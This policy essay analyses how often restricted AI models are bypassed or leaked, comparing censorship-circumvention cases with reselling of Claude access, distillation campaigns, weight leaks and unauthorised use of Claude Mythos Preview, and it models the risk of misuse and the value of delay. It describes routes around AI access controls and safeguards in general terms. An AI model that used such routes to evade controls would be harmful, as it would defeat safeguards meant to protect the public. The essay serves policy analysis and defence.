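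A stolen model also becomes outdated, because it receives no updates and newer open-weight models eventually match it. Hugging Face's page for the model built on Miqu showed only five downloads in a month. That was a repackaged version of a derivative, so the number is weak evidence about Miqu itself, but by then people who wanted a capable model had many legal alternatives. Newer models reduce the demand for a leaked model but not what it can do. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a hospital, it remains dangerous until those flaws are repaired.

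Users would not each need their own copy of leaked weights. One competent operator could run the weights on rented chips and sell access, as the airports and transfer stations do, and the developer could not cut the seller off by closing its accounts.

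## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they predict

The cases range from a firewall around a whole country to one contractor's login.

| Case | People shut out | Who enforced the block | Substitutes at the time | How many got through | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Firewall | China's general public | The Chinese state, at home | Domestic apps for nearly everything | Probably a single-digit percentage of the population | The open internet |
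| Free tool for Beijing students, 2015–17 | Students at two universities | The Chinese state | Domestic apps and news | 18% already had a tool; about 40% of the others used a free one regularly | Mostly search, video and social media |
| Instagram in China, 2014 | Existing users | The Chinese state | None close | About 53% of those who posted publicly, in the first month | The same service, plus other blocked sites |
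| Russia since 2022 | Users of Instagram, YouTube and later Telegram | The Russian state | VK, later Max | 30–45% of adults use a VPN at least occasionally | The blocked platforms |
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Existing users | Italy's data protection authority | GitHub Copilot | Unknown, though searches for VPNs jumped | The same service |
| ChatGPT among Chinese scientists, 2023 | Scientists in a country OpenAI never served | OpenAI | Few | Signs of use in about 20% of preprints | A chatbot for short tasks |
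| Resold Claude, 2025–26 | People and firms in China | Anthropic, without the Chinese state's help | Chinese models six to nine months behind | Perhaps a million internet addresses | Claude, though some resellers swap models |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | Chinese AI companies | Anthropic | Their own models | Seven companies, by Anthropic's count | Training data, but no weights |
| LLaMA and Miqu, 2023–24 | Everyone without approval | Meta and Mistral | Other open models | Anyone with the link, after one leak each | The weights, for good |
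| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Everyone outside Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Public Claude models, weaker at hacking | One small group, as far as anyone knows | Use of the model for at least two weeks |

The circumvention figures count different things (people, papers, companies and internet addresses), so they can't be used to rank the cases. The cases still differ in ways that help forecast whether restricted AI models would leak or be bypassed.

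### Why the rates differ

The lowest percentages include everybody, even people who never wanted the blocked service. Among people who did want it, the rates are far higher: about a third of the Beijing students and nearly four in five of the surveyed bloggers in heavily filtering countries. These rates are a better starting point than 3% for estimating how many people who set out to get a restricted AI model would succeed. But the students and bloggers faced a weak barrier, since a VPN cost a few dollars and sellers did not check who was buying.

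Substitutes explain much of the difference in demand. Margaret Roberts considers an incentive necessary for getting past censorship, and a good domestic app removes that incentive. Fewer people then try to get past the barrier, even though it is no stronger. A developer that sees fewer evaders after a good local model appears may therefore wrongly credit its own controls.

The enforcers had different powers, since a state has police and courts but only the developer runs the service. No enforcer in these cases used both kinds of power against selected users. If a developer and the local government acted together, the bypass rate might be much lower than any rate in the table.

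In most of the cases where large numbers of people got through, competent sellers had turned the bypass into a product, such as VPNs, airports or transfer stations. These sellers depend on a bulk supply of servers or accounts. A reseller of Mythos would instead need an approved organisation's login, and would have to keep the traffic small enough to pass for that organisation's own work. It could therefore serve only a few customers and would probably charge them a lot.

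The cases differ most in how many people gain access when one person succeeds, and for how long. A student's VPN account serves that student and perhaps a roommate. A transfer station can serve thousands of people until somebody shuts it down, and published weights are permanently available to anyone who can run them. A bypass rate therefore helps forecast how many students will get through, but it is almost useless for forecasting the effects of a leak, because one person's decision to publish the weights gives access to everyone with suitable hardware.

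### Forecasting how many get through

A forecast needs separate bypass rates for separate groups:

expected number through = sum over groups of (size × bypass rate)

The next table applies this to an imaginary popular model whose developer blocks one large region. The sizes and rates are illustrative. The 3% for casual users is the Berkman Center's upper estimate of circumvention in heavily filtering countries. The 40% for professionals lies between the rates for the Beijing students and for Instagram's users, and the 70% for companies is loosely based on the distillation campaigns. The cases include no rate for groups planning serious harm, so the 20% for them is a guess.

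| Group | Size | Bypass rate | Number through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 10,000,000 | 3% | 300,000 |
| Professionals who prefer this model | 500,000 | 40% | 200,000 |
| Companies with staff to work on the problem | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Groups planning serious harm | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 10,500,150 | 4.8% | 500,080 |

Fewer than 5% get through, but the number of companies or harmful groups among them barely affects the total of half a million users. If all 50 harmful groups got in, that total would rise by only 40. A new control that halved casual use would remove 150,000 users but might not stop any of the harmful groups.

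For a catastrophic harm, the chance that anybody at all succeeds may matter more than the number. The formula for leaks among authorised users also works here, if N actors try independently and each has the same chance p of success:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 3%, this is about 50% for 23 actors and 95% for 100.

| Chance for each actor | 3 actors | 10 actors | 23 actors | 100 actors |
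|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

These inputs are also illustrative. With 100 actors, a developer would have to hold each actor's chance to about one in 2,000 to keep the overall chance below 5%. With three actors, a chance of 3% each keeps the overall chance below 10%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many groups both want to do great harm with the model and are able to, and evidence from censorship has no bearing on that number.

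A determined actor's chance of getting an account is probably well above 3%, because the 3% includes all the people who never tried. The chance of getting dangerous help is lower than the chance of getting an account, though. The actor also has to avoid detection long enough to finish, and has to get past the model's refusals. If those three steps had chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, the result would be 3% after all:

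20% × 50% × 30% = 3%

Controls like those on Mythos presumably make the first step much harder. One group is known to have got into Mythos Preview, but nobody knows how many others tried.

Real attempts aren't independent, since everybody faces the same control. Suppose there is an even chance that the control has a hole, which each actor then finds with probability 6%, and an even chance that it has none. Each actor's overall chance is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds falls from 95% to about 50%:

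50% × (1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰) ≈ 50%

The expected number of intruders is three in both calculations. With a shared hole, there are either about six intruders or none.

Other kinds of dependence make a breach more likely. Once somebody finds a way in and sells it, everyone else is more likely to get in. Actors can also try more than once. If 23 methods each had an independent 3% chance of working, a single group that tried them all would have a 50% chance of getting in. One distiller sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find the few methods that worked.

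### When the weights leak

Once the weights leak, an actor needs only the skill and hardware to run the model. If 60% of harmful groups had both, each group's chance of getting dangerous help would rise from 3% to about 60%, and with only three harmful groups, the chance that at least one got it would be 94%. Computing gets cheaper each year, so the 60% would probably grow.

The better a developer controls ordinary access, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from a leak. Suppose again that 50 groups plan serious harm, that 30 of them could run leaked weights, and that the chance of a leak in a given year is 5%. With a 20% bypass rate, the expected number of groups with access is:

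95% × 10 + 5% × 30 = 11

If the developer cuts the bypass rate to 1%, the expected number is:

95% × 0.5 + 5% × 30 ≈ 2

The possibility of a leak adds about a tenth to the expected number when controls are loose, but accounts for about three-quarters of it when they are tight. A developer with tight controls would therefore gain more from guarding the weights than from adding another identity check. The 5% is invented, and the absence of known thefts from the leading American companies suggests that public leaks, at least, are rarer than that.

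### Whether friction works or fails

People who think friction works can point out that few people cross the Great Firewall, that Chinese programmers used AI much less than Americans in late 2024, and that resellers often seem to supply a different model from the one advertised. Friction can also deter criminals. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that attackers want easy money and won't do extra work unless they have to. He has seen them use AI for phishing messages and cloned websites, but has seen little sign that they routinely use it to find new flaws, probably because old, unpatched ones still work.

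People who think friction fails can answer that the ones who get through are not a random sample, because controls first deter those who are only half-interested. Zilan Qian's determined users, the Chinese companies that distilled Claude and the virologists with covert accounts all had a strong reason to persist. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack, so they may be holding back now more because they don't need it than because any barrier stops them.

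Much of this disagreement depends on how likely harm is once a group has access. Suppose that 100 groups want to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that controls let only ten of them reach the model. If each group with access has a 1% chance of succeeding, the controls cut the chance of at least one successful attack from 63% to about 10%. If each has a 50% chance, a successful attack is nearly certain even if only ten groups have access.

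Friction is therefore suited to limiting mass misuse, such as fraud and spam, by casual users who give up easily. It can limit rare misuse by capable groups only if the attack remains difficult even with the model's help. That may be true of biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory work. Cyberattacks are more worrying, because a group that turns a flaw into a working attack can sell the method to others who could not have found it themselves. Distillation fits the pessimistic view best, since it takes only a few companies and each can afford to keep trying.

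### Open-weight models as substitutes

Many people who fail to get a restricted model now download or rent another one. DeepSeek's popularity in China, Russia and Iran has probably made people there less interested in getting past American companies' blocks, and their interest should fall further as such models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that either an open-weight or a closed model is good enough for tasks that would take a person less than about eight hours, and that the best open model costs about 60% as much as the leading model. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but independent measurements also show a small gap between open and closed models.

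*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of that gap, dated December 3. For each major open-weight model, it takes the model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so it rises and falls with the timing of releases. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

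Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

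The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The estimates count from a closed model's release or testing, and companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap to the best existing model is larger.

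Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers as a substitute for restricted models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, K3, with much more training. The company noticed that hacking ability rose with this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

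Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

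The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from Maier. The removal undid only about a sixth of the gain over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

Hacking ability evidently comes largely from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The removal also matters less while a rival open-weight model does better on the same test, because an attacker can use that model instead. But Moonshot only wanted to avoid releasing an open model that was better at hacking than any model already available. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

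Even with the removal, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that AISI had built with stronger defences than its earlier ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In June, a group that wanted this level of ability had to deceive Anthropic's vetting staff or find an insider. By November, it could download a model that did as well on these tests.

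The newest closed models are ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run. Neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed it. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one should complete it in the first half of 2027.

A person who uses an open-weight model this way has not bypassed anything, so they don't appear in any count of evaders. The bypass rate for a restricted model could therefore fall while more people gained the ability the restriction was meant to withhold. People using open-weight models would also meet fewer obstacles. The Decoder reported that when British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks.

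Few individuals could run such a model at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy would take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of five to seven of the best AI chips. But the model is legal to host, and companies such as Fireworks and Together rent out access to open-weight models. These companies can refuse a suspicious customer, but the customer can then rent chips and run the model themselves.

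Failed controls may also have helped produce the substitutes, if the American security agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude Fable 5's answers.

### The value of delay

Controls that can't stop an ability from spreading may still delay its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued that delay is the main thing to want from them. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had warned that such restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that they impede good uses as well as bad ones.

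She argues that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. The dangerous skills people worry about, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, are fixed levels of ability, so a policy that aims to keep them from everybody has to cover more people and smaller machines every year. It becomes both more intrusive and less effective.

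Nuclear weapons are different because they still require enriched uranium. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same point and adds that, even with this physical bottleneck, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

Toner calls the time between a frontier model first gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can help the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, add fixes found by AI to common software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She supports the existing practice of keeping new models private for a while, which she calls "precautionary friction", because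 it lengthens the buffer. By this argument, a control can be worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets past it.

How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that attackers get an equivalent five months later. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, fewer than half are left when the attackers arrive. If they repair 2% a month, nine-tenths are left:

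1,000 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 444

1,000 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 904

These rates are invented, but five months is about the delay that the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview achieved, at least by Nathan Lambert's reckoning. Lambert, who writes about open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights by early September.

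In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also gives the main reply to the case for delay, that this delay may have gained little. Early in the autumn, he wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little visible damage, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

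Lambert became less confident within weeks. In October 2026, which some people call "Black October", researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and responders struggled to keep up. He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The wave is hard to interpret, because defenders who use AI to find and repair flaws also produce disclosures. It doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had been able to use the same tools in April, before anybody began the repairs.

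Fixing a flaw doesn't protect people until they install the fix. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click on a link. Defenders who use a delay to publish fixes faster than they deliver them may therefore help attackers, and the useful part of the buffer is shorter than the lag between models.

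Restriction also keeps the model from many defenders. Moonshot justifies open release partly by saying it helps people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. Anthropic addresses this by giving Mythos to selected defenders first, but a small hospital or water company outside the programme has to wait for its suppliers to send fixes.

The delay has shrunk since Toner described open equivalents as arriving months or years after the frontier. The 2026 estimates for hacking run from four to seven months. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Toner had already written that the buffer might prove too short or the defences too hard to build, and that she would not like the world's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

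Circumvention can shorten the delay further. Distillation helps the makers of open-weight models catch up, so Anthropic's recent measures against it may lengthen the delay, although it is too early to see this in the estimates. A public leak of a restricted model's weights would end the delay at once for anyone able to run them.
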